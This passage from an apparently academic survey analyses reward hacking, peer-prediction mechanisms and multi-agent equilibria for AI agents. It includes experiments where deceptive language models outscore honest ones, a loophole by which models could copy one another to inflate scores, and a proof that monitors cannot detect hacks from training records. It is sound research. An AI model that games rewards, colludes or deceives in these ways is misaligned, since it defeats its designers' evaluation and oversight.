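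Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that gaming is the expected result of limited evaluation. Their model has one agent, so an equilibrium is an optimum. A task has many qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the agent divides a fixed amount of effort among all the qualities. More effort on a quality always improves it, with diminishing returns. The agent's objective puts weight λ on the evaluation and 1 − λ on the designer's true goals.

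Suppose a designer values two qualities equally, and there are 100 units of effort to divide between them. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only the first quality and gives it the same weight the designer does.

| λ | Effort on the measured quality | Effort on the unmeasured quality | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the ideal) | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
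| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |

Each row is the agent's only optimum, because the diminishing returns rule out ties. Wang and Huang prove that if λ is above 0 in this model, the agent always puts too little effort into unmeasured qualities. They add that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent can use, because tools interact in pairs. If every pair matters, there are at least 55 qualities with 10 tools and at least 210 with 20. With five checks per tool, the developers would cover at most 50 of the 55 but only 100 of the 210.

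Their conclusion that reward hacking is structural, and not a correctable bug, is stronger than the model supports. The conclusion holds only if effort is scarce and higher measured quality keeps earning more reward. In the leap-year task, the reward stops rising once the three tests pass, so an agent with effort to spare loses no reward by fixing the bug properly. The model also oddly implies that if the designer sets the evaluation's weights to zero, the agent follows only the true goals and its effort is ideal. This follows because the model takes those goals as given and leaves out how training produced them.

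Their reply to the objection that a single judge could score the agent's whole performance is also weak. They answer that one score can carry only one dimension of feedback. But a single score equal to the designer's own total valuation would give the agent exactly the right incentives, because it would respond correctly to every quality. Real judges probably fall short of this, which supports a weaker version of their claim.

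The rival view also has support from a general theorem by Skalse and colleagues, who proved that non-trivial proxies are hackable over the set of all policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem with a corrected version of a companion result, which says that almost any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Both results concern hackability, so neither settles whether the optima are good.

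### Which cases fit which view

Observed cases divide between the accounts according to what the intended and unintended solutions earn.

| Case | Intended solution earns the maximum? | Unintended solution earns the maximum? | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing trains by name instead of giving a rule | yes | yes | several optima |
| Rewriting the test file, if the model can solve every puzzle | yes | yes | several optima |
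| Rewriting the test file, if the model solves 78% of puzzles | no, 0.78 | yes, 1 | failure of incentive compatibility |
| Running to the right in CoinRun, during training | yes | yes | several optima |
| Flattery or padding that raters score above a better answer | no | yes | failure of incentive compatibility |
| Neglecting a quality that nobody measures, when effort is scarce | no | yes | limited evaluation |
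| Well-formatted wrong answers from the medical search agent | yes | no | neither, since training had not reached an optimum |

Flattery and padding are Wang and Huang's own examples. If raters can't easily tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasant mistake, the reward overweights how pleased the user is, and the agent does best by pleasing the user. If scores rise with length while the designer wants concise answers, the best policy is to be wordy. A small bonus can't fix these cases because the unintended solution scores higher by a definite amount, so the designer has to change the weights enough to more than close that gap.

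The second and third rows show that the same reward function can fit either account, depending on how often the model succeeds honestly. To tell which problem she has, a designer has to compare the reward for gaming with both the reward the model gets when it tries honestly and the reward for a perfect solution. Exact ties may be rarer in practice than the formal examples suggest, because few models solve every task.

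*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on training with images and text, traces opportunities for reward hacking to two faults in the reward: asymmetric incentives and an unreliable verifier. Asymmetric incentives fit the rival view, since the agent gets more reward by favouring one kind of answer. An unreliable verifier can cause either problem, depending on whether it also rejects some right answers.

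## Rewards for several AI agents at once

Sometimes a designer can't tell good work from bad, but a second AI agent can. Suppose two agents review the same program and each can see whether it works. The designer can't check either verdict, but she can compare the two and make each agent's reward depend on the other's report.

Rewarding several agents at once brings back the economists' problem in its original form. The reward for each agent's policy depends on the other agents' policies, so each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, as with the workers in Winter's team contract.

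### Scoring one agent's report against another's

Bergemann and colleagues give an example with two agents and a state that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each agent has a private signal, H or L. In state 1 both have H. In state 0 one has H and the other L, and each agent is equally likely to have L. Each agent then takes action 0 or action 1. The human gets 1 if both actions match the state and nothing otherwise. Each agent prefers action 1, which is worth 1 to it in either state.

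The state is 1 exactly when both signals are H. The human can't see the signals, so she asks each agent to report its own. She tells both agents to take action 1 if both report H, and action 0 otherwise.

The reward has to make the agents obey and report honestly. To enforce obedience, it imposes an unlimited penalty if the actions differ from the instructions. It also deducts 1 from an agent that takes action 1 as instructed, which cancels the agent's preference for that action. The agents are then indifferent to which action they take, and only the rest of the reward, a score based on the two reports, matters to them.

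The score treats each report as a forecast of the other agent's report. An agent with H should assign probability 2/3 to the other having H and 1/3 to the other having L. An agent with L knows that the other has H. The score is twice the forecast probability of the other agent's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of the forecast probabilities. This formula, the *quadratic scoring rule*, gives the highest expected score to a forecaster who states her true beliefs. For example, a report of H scores 2 · 2/3 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 7/9 if the other agent also reports H.

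| An agent's score | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Reports L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent with H expects a reward of ⅔ · 7/9 + ⅓ · 1/9 = 5/9 from reporting H and ⅔ · 1 − ⅓ · 1 = 1/3 from reporting L. An agent with L expects 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases, so honest reporting by both agents is an equilibrium, and in it the human always gets 1.

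Bergemann and colleagues prove that the method works for any behaviour the agents can carry out, as long as agents with different private information have different beliefs about the other agents. The designer multiplies the score by a number large enough to outweigh anything an agent could gain by lying. She can do this because rewards for AI agents can be free, but she needs to know what an agent with each kind of private information believes about the others.

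### A bad equilibrium under the same score

Bergemann and colleagues require honesty to be an equilibrium, but not the only one. The following calculation is not in their paper, but it uses only their numbers and definitions. Suppose agent 1 reports L and agent 2 reports H, whatever their signals, and both follow the human's instructions.

| Deviation | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 reports H | 1 | 7/9 |
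| Agent 2 reports L | 1/9 | −1 |
| Either agent disobeys, whatever it reports | 1 or 1/9 | unlimited penalty |

This table is the same whatever signals the agents receive. An agent's signal helps it predict the other's signal, but the other's report no longer depends on that signal. So neither agent gains by changing its report, whether for one signal or for both. If agent 1 reports H, the human tells both agents to take action 1, but the deduction cancels agent 1's gain from that, leaving it with 7/9.

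Neither agent gains by deviating, and the equilibrium is strict. The human always receives one L and one H, so both agents always take action 0. That matches the state half the time, and her expected payoff falls from 1 to 1/2. She could have had the same by ordering action 0 without asking anyone anything. (Joint disobedience is technically an equilibrium too, because the penalty falls on both agents if either disobeys. Penalising each agent only for its own action would remove it.)

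A larger multiplier on the score doesn't help, since it scales every entry in the table equally. Agent 1 prefers this outcome to honesty. It gets 1 and agent 2 gets 1/9, whereas under honesty each agent's expected score is ¾ · 5/9 + ¼ · 1 = 2/3. If the agents can randomise, there is also an equilibrium in which each reports H with probability 5/6 regardless of its signal. Each then expects 2/3, the same as under honesty, and the human again gets 1/2.

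In this example, no other way of scoring the reports would solve the problem. If the set of messages is finite and the rewards are finite and depend only on the messages and actions, an agent's reward for a given combination of messages and actions is the same in both states and for all signals. By Nash's theorem, every finite game has an equilibrium, possibly a randomised one, so the agents can play an equilibrium of this game while ignoring their signals. An agent gains nothing by using its own signal if the others ignore theirs. The actions are then unrelated to the state, so the human gets at most 1/2.

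Maskin's condition fails here too, because no agent's preferences change between state 0 and state 1. Any reason an agent has to object to a false report would also apply if the report were true. This argument does not hold if the reward can depend on the state itself, but a designer who eventually learned the state could reward the agents for matching it and would not need their reports.

### Two biased agents that pull in opposite directions

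Bergemann and colleagues also give an example in which the intended outcome, or something very close to it, is the only equilibrium. Two agents observe a number θ, and each chooses an action. The human wants both actions to equal θ, and her loss is the sum of the squared errors. Agent 1 wants its action to equal θ + b₁, and agent 2 wants its action to equal θ + b₂. The human doesn't know the biases b₁ and b₂, but she knows the decreasing function that gives b₂ from b₁.

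The simplest such curve is b₂ = −b₁. The reward formula then amounts to penalizing each agent by a multiple of the squared difference between the two actions. The multiple depends on a parameter that the designer chooses, and one possible value is 4.5.

Suppose the biases are −0.2 and 0.2. Without the charge, the agents choose θ − 0.2 and θ + 0.2. With it, if x₁ and x₂ are the agents' distances from θ, their best replies are

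x₁ = (9x₂ − 0.4)/11 and x₂ = (9x₁ + 0.4)/11.

These two lines cross only once, at x₁ = −0.02 and x₂ = 0.02. The human's loss falls from 0.08 to 0.0008, and a larger charge brings it as close to zero as she likes. The agents are biased in opposite directions, and the charge keeps their actions close together, so their biases cancel out. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique for every state and for every pair of biases on the curve.

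The equilibrium is unique partly because the agents care about θ. The agents in the scoring example instead wanted action 1 whatever the state. If these two agents cared only about the reward, any two equal actions would avoid the penalty, so there would be infinitely many equilibria.

The unique equilibrium is a good one because the biases lie on a known curve. If both biases were 0.2 instead, both agents would choose θ + 0.2, agree perfectly and incur no charge. That would still be the only equilibrium, and both actions would be wrong. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not lie on a known curve, and they regard how best to couple rewards in that case as an open problem. AI agents from the same training process seem at least as likely to have biases in the same direction as in opposite directions.

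### Paying for agreement

Researchers in a field called *peer prediction* were working on the same difficulty long before anyone considered it in AI agents. The field studies how to get honest answers from people, such as online raters, when nobody can check the answers. The simplest method, *output agreement*, pays people when they give the same answer.

Suppose 80% of programs work, and each of two reviewers judges a program correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Each reviewer earns 1 if their verdicts agree. If both are honest, they agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Honesty is an equilibrium, because a reviewer who judges a program broken can expect the other to agree about 65% of the time. Always saying "works" without looking is also an equilibrium. Both reviewers then earn 1 every time, but their verdicts give no information about the programs.

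Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) credits them with the first mechanism in which truth-telling is a strict equilibrium without verification. Their mechanism requires the designer to know how the participants' information is related, as in the example of Bergemann and colleagues. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) gets this knowledge from the participants. But making honesty a strict equilibrium doesn't remove the other equilibria.

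In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh based rewards on several tasks instead of one. In a simple version of their idea, two reviewers earn 1 for agreeing about the same program and lose 1 when their verdicts on two different programs match. Agreement unrelated to the programs then earns nothing on average. The table applies this rule to the two reviewers.

| What both reviewers do | Agree on the same program | Agree on two different programs | Expected pay |
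|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.82 | 0.615 | 0.205 |
| Always say "works" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they find | 0.82 | 0.615 | 0.205 |

Honesty now earns a higher reward than any uninformative strategy. Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, call such a mechanism *strongly truthful*, since the truthful equilibrium gives the highest reward. But as the last row shows, two reviewers who both reverse their verdicts get the same reward as honest ones, because the reversed verdicts are just as closely related to each other.

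Dasgupta and Ghosh's method is for questions with two possible answers. Shnayder and colleagues extended it to any number of answers with the *Correlated Agreement* mechanism, which rewards pairs of answers that tend to occur together, even when they aren't identical. No equilibrium earns a higher reward than honesty, and honesty earns a strictly higher reward than any strategy that ignores the task. Shnayder and colleagues call this weaker guarantee *informed truthfulness*.

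This guarantee is weaker because some distortions may not reduce a reviewer's expected reward. Suppose reviewers can answer "works", "crashes" or "hangs", and a report of either fault makes both faults more likely in the other reviewer's report. The mechanism then treats "crashes" and "hangs" alike, so a reviewer can call every fault a crash and expect the same reward. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that this cannot happen if no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations with the other reviewer's answers. The designer must know which correlations are positive and which are negative, or estimate this from reports on many tasks, which makes the guarantee only approximate.

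Another solution, from Kong and Schoenebeck, pays participants according to the *mutual information* between their reports, a measure of how much one person's reports reveal about the other's. Garbling a report can't increase mutual information. Their mechanism is always truthful, and it is strongly truthful if no two answers carry the same evidence about what the other person will say. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) goes further by making honesty a best reply whatever the others do. These methods assume that the tasks are alike and independent. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes this as the defining assumption of the multi-task approach.

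None of these mechanisms removes the uninformative equilibrium. The argument from Nash's theorem applies to any finite scheme that pays people only according to their reports, if they care only about their pay. Under the method of Dasgupta and Ghosh, a reviewer whose partner always says "works" expects 0 from every strategy, including honesty. She has no reason to start looking at the programs, and any effort this takes would discourage her.

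The mechanisms leave the bad equilibrium in place but give it a lower reward than the intended one. This improves on output agreement, which rewards people for not looking, and on the score of Bergemann and colleagues, under which agent 1 does better when both agents ignore their signals. But the designer still has to rely on the participants to coordinate on the equilibrium with the highest reward.

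### Language models that check one another

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, the *expert*, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another model's answer. The model whose answer the expert read earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

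For example, if reading model A's answer raises the expert's estimate for model B's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, A's reward is log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. If the estimate instead falls to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69. The expert doesn't need to know the right answer and can be much weaker than the models it scores.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem applies when all the models and experts share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. A second theorem allows different priors and shows that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if there are enough models and experts. The theorems don't rule out other equilibria, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they cover lies by a single model but not collusion. An answer counts as honest here if it is the one the model itself arrived at,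 so under the main theorem's assumptions, models that all share a misconception are in equilibrium when they repeat it.

In the training experiment, a first round of training on 50,000 deceptive answers damaged an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A second round, meant to repair it, used 120,000 pairs of answers to teach the model to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score. The answers came from four copies of the model, one of which had instructions to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. The second round recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

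The result shows that the score can separate true answers from false ones when most of the answers are honest. It doesn't show which equilibrium a group of models would reach. The answers and scores were fixed before training began, so no model's reward changed as another model learned.

Another experiment, more directly relevant to bad equilibria, varied how many of four models were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they outscored the honest ones. This suggests that an honest minority would do better by becoming deceptive too.

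The results were better with a 360-million-parameter expert. Qiu and colleagues compared each model's score with what that model would have earned by switching between honesty and deception while the others' answers stayed the same, as the definition of an equilibrium requires. Honesty earned higher scores on the whole, even when three of the four models were deceptive, so joint lying of the kind they tested was usually not an equilibrium in that setting.

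They find that small experts generally resist deception better than large ones. Their explanation is that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on what the other models wrote, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more. The pattern persisted when the models came from different families, and with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

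The scores are noisy, though. Across 36 pairings of experts and models, the honest copy outscored the deceptive copy on 44% to 81% of questions. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

A fixed expert may also create a loophole that the theory rules out. In an equilibrium of the theoretical game, the experts' probabilities match how the models answer. If every model always wrote the same odd sentence, the experts would already give it a high probability and nobody would earn anything. An expert that doesn't learn would give the sentence a very low probability, then a much higher one after seeing it in another model's answer, so the models could earn a high score by copying one another. Qiu and colleagues do not report training models against the score for long enough, or together, to show whether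 this would happen.

### Changing the payoffs directly

A designer who can see what each agent does can remove bad equilibria more directly. Suppose the two reviewers each earn 1 for agreeing, as under output agreement, and checking a program lowers a reviewer's payoff by 0.05. A reviewer who checks and one who always says "works" agree with probability 0.74.

| A reviewer's expected payoff | Other reviewer checks | Other reviewer doesn't check |
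|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports honestly | 0.82 − 0.05 = 0.77 | 0.74 − 0.05 = 0.69 |
| Says "works" without checking | 0.74 | 1 |

It is a strict equilibrium for both reviewers to check, and another for neither to check. If the designer promises each reviewer an extra 0.32 for checking when the other doesn't, checking alone yields 1.01 instead of 0.69, so checking is better whatever the other reviewer does. Both reviewers then check, so the designer never has to give the extra 0.32.

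This is an instance of *k-implementation*, introduced by Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*. They consider an outsider who can't change a game's rules or punish anyone but can reliably promise extra payments. The only assumption about the players is that they avoid dominated strategies. The number k is the most that the outsider may have to pay once everyone behaves this way. For a single target combination of strategies, the lowest possible cost is the sum, over all players, of what each could gain by deviating alone from the target:

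k = Σᵢ max (player i's payoff from deviating − player i's payoff from the target).

The cost is therefore zero exactly when the target is already a Nash equilibrium. If checking lowered a reviewer's payoff by 0.1 in the example, a reviewer whose partner checked would get 0.72 from checking and 0.74 from not checking. The target would no longer be an equilibrium, and the outsider would have to pay each reviewer 0.02. When the outsider would accept any of several outcomes, finding the cheapest set of promises is NP-hard. *Game Implementation* (Chen, Haydn and colleagues, 2022) studies which features of a game make this computation difficult.

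The promise works only if the designer can see who checked, perhaps from a log showing that an agent ran the program. Winter's employer, who sees only the project's result, can't make such a promise. Even a log doesn't show whether a reviewer reported its findings honestly.

*The Game Changer Problem* is about a designer who can use only payoffs from a fixed list, and it gives the number of values she needs to make her target the only equilibrium. If the players' interests can differ in any way, two values are enough, such as pass and fail. Each player gets the higher value for its target action and the lower value for any other action, whatever the others do. The reviewers would each get 1 for checking and 0 for not checking. This removes the dependence on the other reviewer's action, which caused the multiple equilibria.

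In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss. For the target outcome to be a strict equilibrium, each player must do worse by deviating alone. The first player's payoff must therefore fall if the first player deviates and rise if the second does, so it needs at least three possible values. If two AI debaters compete before a judge who always declares a winner, and their strategies fully determine who wins, no pair of strategies can be a strict equilibrium. A strict equilibrium becomes possible if the judge can also declare a draw.

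With three payoff values, making the target a strict equilibrium is enough to make it the only equilibrium, because a strict equilibrium in unrandomised strategies is always unique in a finite zero-sum game. In other games, the method's designers require every player's target action to be better than its alternatives whatever the others do. This guarantees a unique equilibrium but isn't necessary for one, so it can change the payoffs more than uniqueness requires. Their algorithm finds the smallest change that meets this stricter requirement. They also point out that an attacker could use the method to steer other people's agents, and that the tampering would be hard to spot if the new payoffs came from the usual list of values.

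McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria*, design rewards for games that unfold over many steps. The rewards must stay between −B and B, and the target must be a strict equilibrium. They consider the usual practice of relying on indifferent agents to follow the target a security flaw, since an agent that loses nothing by deviating may well deviate.

A strict Nash equilibrium can't involve randomised behaviour, just as no reward can make a randomised policy the only optimum. More kinds of behaviour can be strict equilibria if a device sends each agent a private recommendation, as in a correlated equilibrium. The honest equilibrium in the example of Bergemann and colleagues works this way. The agents' scores don't depend on their signals, so the signals act only as private recommendations to report H or L. An agent that ignores its recommendation loses 2/9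 on average.

McMahan and colleagues argue that strictness makes behaviour predictable. In their argument, the designer publishes the rewards and recommends the target, the agents verify that it is a strict equilibrium, and following it is then their only rational choice. As stated, though, the result assumes that each agent believes the others will follow the recommendation too. The agents are also in a strict equilibrium if agent 1 always reports L and agent 2 always reports H. If agent 2 expects agent 1 to report L, it loses 10/9 by reporting L itself, whatever its signal and whatever the human has recommended.

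## Which optimum or equilibrium is actually reached

If agent 2 expects agent 1 to follow the human's recommendation, the bad equilibrium never arises. More generally, a bad equilibrium or optimum harms the designer only if the participants or a training run reach it. A designer who accepts partial implementation assumes they won't. Economists have tested this assumption in the laboratory, and AI researchers have begun to work out when it fails in training.

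### People in the laboratory

A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if honesty is a dominant strategy, as it is in the second-price auction. Many strategy-proof mechanisms still have a continuum of Nash equilibria (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2006, *Secure implementation experiments*). A strategy-proof mechanism is *secure* if every Nash equilibrium gives the same outcome as honesty. One example is the Groves mechanism when people have single-peaked preferences, meaning each person has a favourite level of something and likes other levels less the further they are from it.

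Suppose a town is choosing the brightness of a street lamp for two neighbours, Fay and Gus. Fay's ideal level is 4 and Gus's is 8, and each loses the square of the distance between the actual level and their ideal. Both report an ideal, and the town sets the brightness to the average of the two reports. Each then pays the square of the distance between that average and the ideal the other reported. If Gus reports 8, Fay's losses are as follows.

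| Fay reports | Brightness | Her loss from the lamp | Her payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (honest) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Whatever Gus reports, Fay's total loss is lower when she reports 4 than when she reports anything else, so honesty is the only equilibrium. In the auction, by contrast, a bidder who is sure to lose is no worse off bidding 0.

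Cason and colleagues had subjects use two strategy-proof mechanisms, one with many Nash equilibria and one with a single equilibrium. Subjects played the dominant strategy clearly more often in the second, so a dominant strategy isn't always enough to bring people to the honest equilibrium. But the experiment doesn't show that people coordinated on a bad equilibrium. In a mechanism like the street lamp's, a misreport always costs money, and that alone could explain the difference in play.

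Cabrales, Charness and Corchón (2003), in *An experiment on Nash implementation*, tested a version of Maskin's general mechanism on groups of three. There were three states (red, yellow and green) and three outcomes. In every state the intended outcome was one member's favourite, another's second choice and the third's worst. All three knew the state, and each announced a state, an outcome and a number from 1 to 3. If all three named the same state, they got the outcome intended for it. If only two did, they still got that outcome unless the dissenter was one particular member, who could overturn it. If all three named different states, the sum of their numbers determined which member got the outcome they had announced.

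As with Maskin's mechanism, the only bad equilibria involve randomising. Honesty is only a weak equilibrium, because the member who gets their worst outcome loses nothing by lying when the others are honest. A second treatment made the honest equilibria strict by imposing a fine of 100 or 200 pesetas on any lone dissenter whose dissent changed nothing. Payoffs ranged from 500 to 1,500 pesetas. Each treatment had 30 subjects, who changed groups every round for ten rounds and made 100 group decisions.

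| | No fine | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Intended outcome reached | 68% | 80% |
| All three told the truth, as in equilibrium | 13% | 20% |
| Truthful reports by the member who gets their favourite | 93% | 90% |
| Truthful reports by the member who gets their second choice | 55% | 66% |
| Truthful reports by the member who gets their worst | 23% | 44% |

A planner who always assumed the most common state would have been right no more than 60% of the time in any session. The mechanism did better, but in 55 of its 68 successes without the fine, at least one member wasn't playing an equilibrium strategy. The rules allow for one useless lie, so the group gets the right outcome if the favoured member and one other are truthful.

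These results are awkward for both sides. The mechanism's only bad equilibria are in randomised strategies, yet it failed about a third of the time without the fine, so removing the other bad equilibria didn't ensure good outcomes. But people who weren't in equilibrium usually produced the intended outcome. The success rate showed no trend over the ten rounds, and the experiment was too short to show what behaviour the subjects would have settled into.

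Sequential mechanisms have done less well. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested Moore and Repullo's method, in which the buyer announces the quality and the seller may challenge. The method failed to induce truth-telling in a substantial number of cases, even when both sides knew the value of the good for certain. Its intended equilibrium is unique only if each player expects the others to reason correctly at every later step.

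### Participants who lie only for gain

In Cabrales and colleagues' data, the least favoured members told the truth 23% of the time, which is hard to explain by money alone. When the favoured member tells the truth, a truthful report guarantees the least favoured member their worst outcome, while either lie sometimes brings something better. Cabrales and colleagues suggest that a taste for honesty, combined with mild risk aversion, explains the truthful reports. In their calibration, a member who valued telling the truth at about 190 pesetas would have been indifferent among the three reports.

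Much less honesty than this can remove the need for monotonicity. Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, call a person *partially honest* if she strictly prefers a true report whenever it leads to an outcome at least as good for her as a false one would. She still lies if lying gets her a better outcome. Dutta and Sen prove that with three or more participants, at least one of them partially honest, a mechanism can fully implement any rule that satisfies no veto power. The designer doesn't have to know who the honest person is.

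In their mechanism, each participant announces a state, an outcome and a positive whole number. If all participants, or all but one, agree on a state and on an outcome acceptable in that state, that outcome occurs, so a lone dissenter cannot change the result. Otherwise, whoever announced the highest number gets the outcome they announced.

In the vote among seven people, the option with the most first places wins, a rule that isn't monotonic. After the last two voters move y above z, y should win. Suppose all seven still report the old rankings, under which x wins. In Maskin's mechanism nobody could gain by objecting, since x hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking. Here, a partially honest voter switches to the true rankings. The other six still agree, so x still wins, but she prefers having told the truth. The unanimous lie is therefore not an equilibrium.

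The honest voter's dissent doesn't change the winner, but it lets any of the other six voters dissent too, name the highest number and choose the winner. If none of them wants to, all six must rank x first, and the no-veto-power condition would then make x acceptable. Only three of the seven voters rank x first, so y wins in every equilibrium. In Maskin's terms, the honest voter supplies the missing preference reversal, because she prefers x with a true report to x with a false one, and the true report differs between the states. Kartik and Tercieux, in *Implementation with Evidence*, reach a similar conclusion from a weaker form of monotonicity, which every single-outcome rule satisfies when people have small preferences for honesty.

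The proof still uses a contest over the highest number, which has the weaknesses described earlier. Dutta and Sen don't need this contest if everyone is partially honest and preferences have a suitable structure, as in ordinary exchange economies. Telling the truth is then strictly dominant. With two participants, some restrictions remain even if both are partially honest, but a rule that always picks efficient outcomes no longer has to be dictatorial.

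The theorem is also sensitive to what people want to be honest about. *Partially-honest Nash Implementation with Non-connected Honesty Standards* (Lombardi and Yoshihara, 2016) studies participants who may care about reporting truthfully only on themselves and some of the others. A voter who cares only about reporting the first three voters' rankings truthfully has no reason to object to a lie about the last two. Maskin monotonicity is necessary again if every participant is someone whom at least one other person doesn't care about reporting on truthfully, and if any combination of individual preferences is possible. This is because the only honest person may be someone who doesn't mind the lie.

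The designer can avoid this if she knows that enough voters are honest. If three of the seven are honest, she can ask each voter to report on themselves and four neighbours, with the neighbours chosen so that five people report on each voter. Only two people don't report on any given voter, so at least one honest voter does. The no-veto-power condition is then sufficient again.

### Learners that settle on the safer equilibrium

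Theories of honesty assume that participants are in some equilibrium, but agents that learn by trial and error may not reach one. Garrido-Merchán lists the idea that learning leads to Nash equilibrium among the correspondences that fail. No general procedure in which each agent adapts without using the others' payoffs reaches Nash equilibrium in every game. When several equilibria exist and learning is noisy, independent learners tend to settle on the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, the safer choice for someone unsure what the other will do, even when another equilibrium is better for everyone.

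Winter's two-worker example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each worker has a bonus of 2.1, and one worker at a time reconsiders and chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(payoff/0.1), so a mistake is rarer the more it lowers the worker's payoff.

| Colleague's action | Payoff from working | Payoff from shirking | Chance of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 0.89 | 0.84 | 62% |
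| Shirks | −0.16 | 0.42 | 0.3% |

A worker loses only 0.05 by shirking while the other works, but 0.58 by working while the other shirks, so workers often leave joint effort but hardly ever start working alone. In the long run, the pair spends about 200 times as much time in joint shirking as in joint effort, although both workers would prefer joint effort.

Selection shifts toward the good equilibrium when a worker who thinks the colleague equally likely to work or shirk does better by working. That requires a bonus above 1/0.35, or about 2.86, and an expected total payment of about 5.1, which is between the 3.6 the employer pays if she relies on the good equilibrium and the 6.3 she pays to exclude the bad one with public bonuses.

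### How training moves between tied solutions

A single model in training doesn't have to coordinate with other agents, but it too ends up at one of several optima. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyses how this happens when the verifier is fixed and never rejects a correct answer. It calls wrong answers that the verifier accepts *hacks*. It also assumes *gradient flow*, an idealised form of training that continuously moves the model's parameters in the direction that increases expected reward fastest.

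Let p_G, p_H and p_N be the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and a rejected answer. The acceptance rate, which is also the expected reward, is p = p_G + p_H, and the *hacked share* is q = p_H/p. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, the direction that raises the probability fastest in percentage terms. The hacked share rises whenever the ratio p_H/p_G does.

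1. The logarithm of p_H/p_G changes at the rate (s_H − s_G) · g, where g is the gradient of p.
2. Since p = p_G + p_H, g = p[(1 − q)s_G + q s_H]. Since p also equals 1 − p_N, g = −(1 − p)s_N.
3. Multiplying the first expression by 1 − p and the second by p, then adding them, gives g = p(1 − p)[(s_G − s_N) + q(s_H − s_G)].
4. Substituting this into step 1 gives the rate

p(1 − p) [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² ].

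The hacked share grows if and only if the expression in square brackets is positive.

The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative and increases with q. Hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to how often the model already produces them, so the upward push on the hacked share gets stronger as that share grows. The first term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, can have either sign. It is positive if whatever makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones also makes hacks more likely than correct answers. If it is negative and large enough to outweigh the hack bias, the hacked share falls.

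In the simplest version of the leap-year task, the model has one adjustable score for each of F, S and N. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows if it is already above one half. Suppose the model starts with F at 30%, S at 40% and N at 30%. S makes up 57% of accepted answers, so the hacked share rises. At first F becomes more common too, because both F and S gain at the expense of N, but later F declines. S eventually takes over completely, though ever more slowly. Training therefore converges to whichever of F and S starts out more common, even though both receive the same reward.

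The formula also explains why a small amount of cheating can spread. Suppose the model can only choose between an honest attempt, which works 78% of the time, and cheating, which always works. Any change that makes failed honest attempts rarer makes successful ones rarer by the same percentage, so s_G equals s_N and leakage is zero. Hack bias is positive however rare cheating is, so cheating always grows. This fits Khalifa and colleagues' finding that about 1% cheating examples can be enough for cheating to spread.

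Simulations on a small artificial task followed the theory. The starting acceptance rate was always two thirds. When hacks began as 10% of accepted answers, correctness and reward rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell while reward kept rising, and at 50%, correctness fell throughout. Changing the rejected answers, while keeping the accepted ones and their starting shares fixed, determined whether correctness fell early, late or not at all. A designer therefore can't predict which of the tied solutions training will reach by looking only at the solutions that earn reward.

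The growth condition is local, since all the quantities in it change as the model does. Real training also takes finite steps based on samples, so the condition doesn't determine where a particular run will end.

### What the training record can't reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no method of watching for hacks and stepping in when they appear can guarantee success using only the training record, even if the record includes every prompt, answer, verdict, parameter and gradient.

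Suppose two worlds have the same verifier and the same model, but F is the correct program and S a hack in the first, while in the second the library's users want 1900 to be the only exceptional century, so S is correct and F is the hack. Training doesn't depend on which program is correct, so with the same random choices the two runs are identical.

- **Detection.** Consider a third world, in which every accepted answer is correct. Its record is the same as well, so a monitor raises the alarm equally often whether or not hacks exist.
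- **Identification.** Suppose the monitor knows that some accepted answers are hacks. Whatever it concludes about a particular answer, it is wrong in one of the first two worlds. Its chance of error is at least one half in at least one of them.
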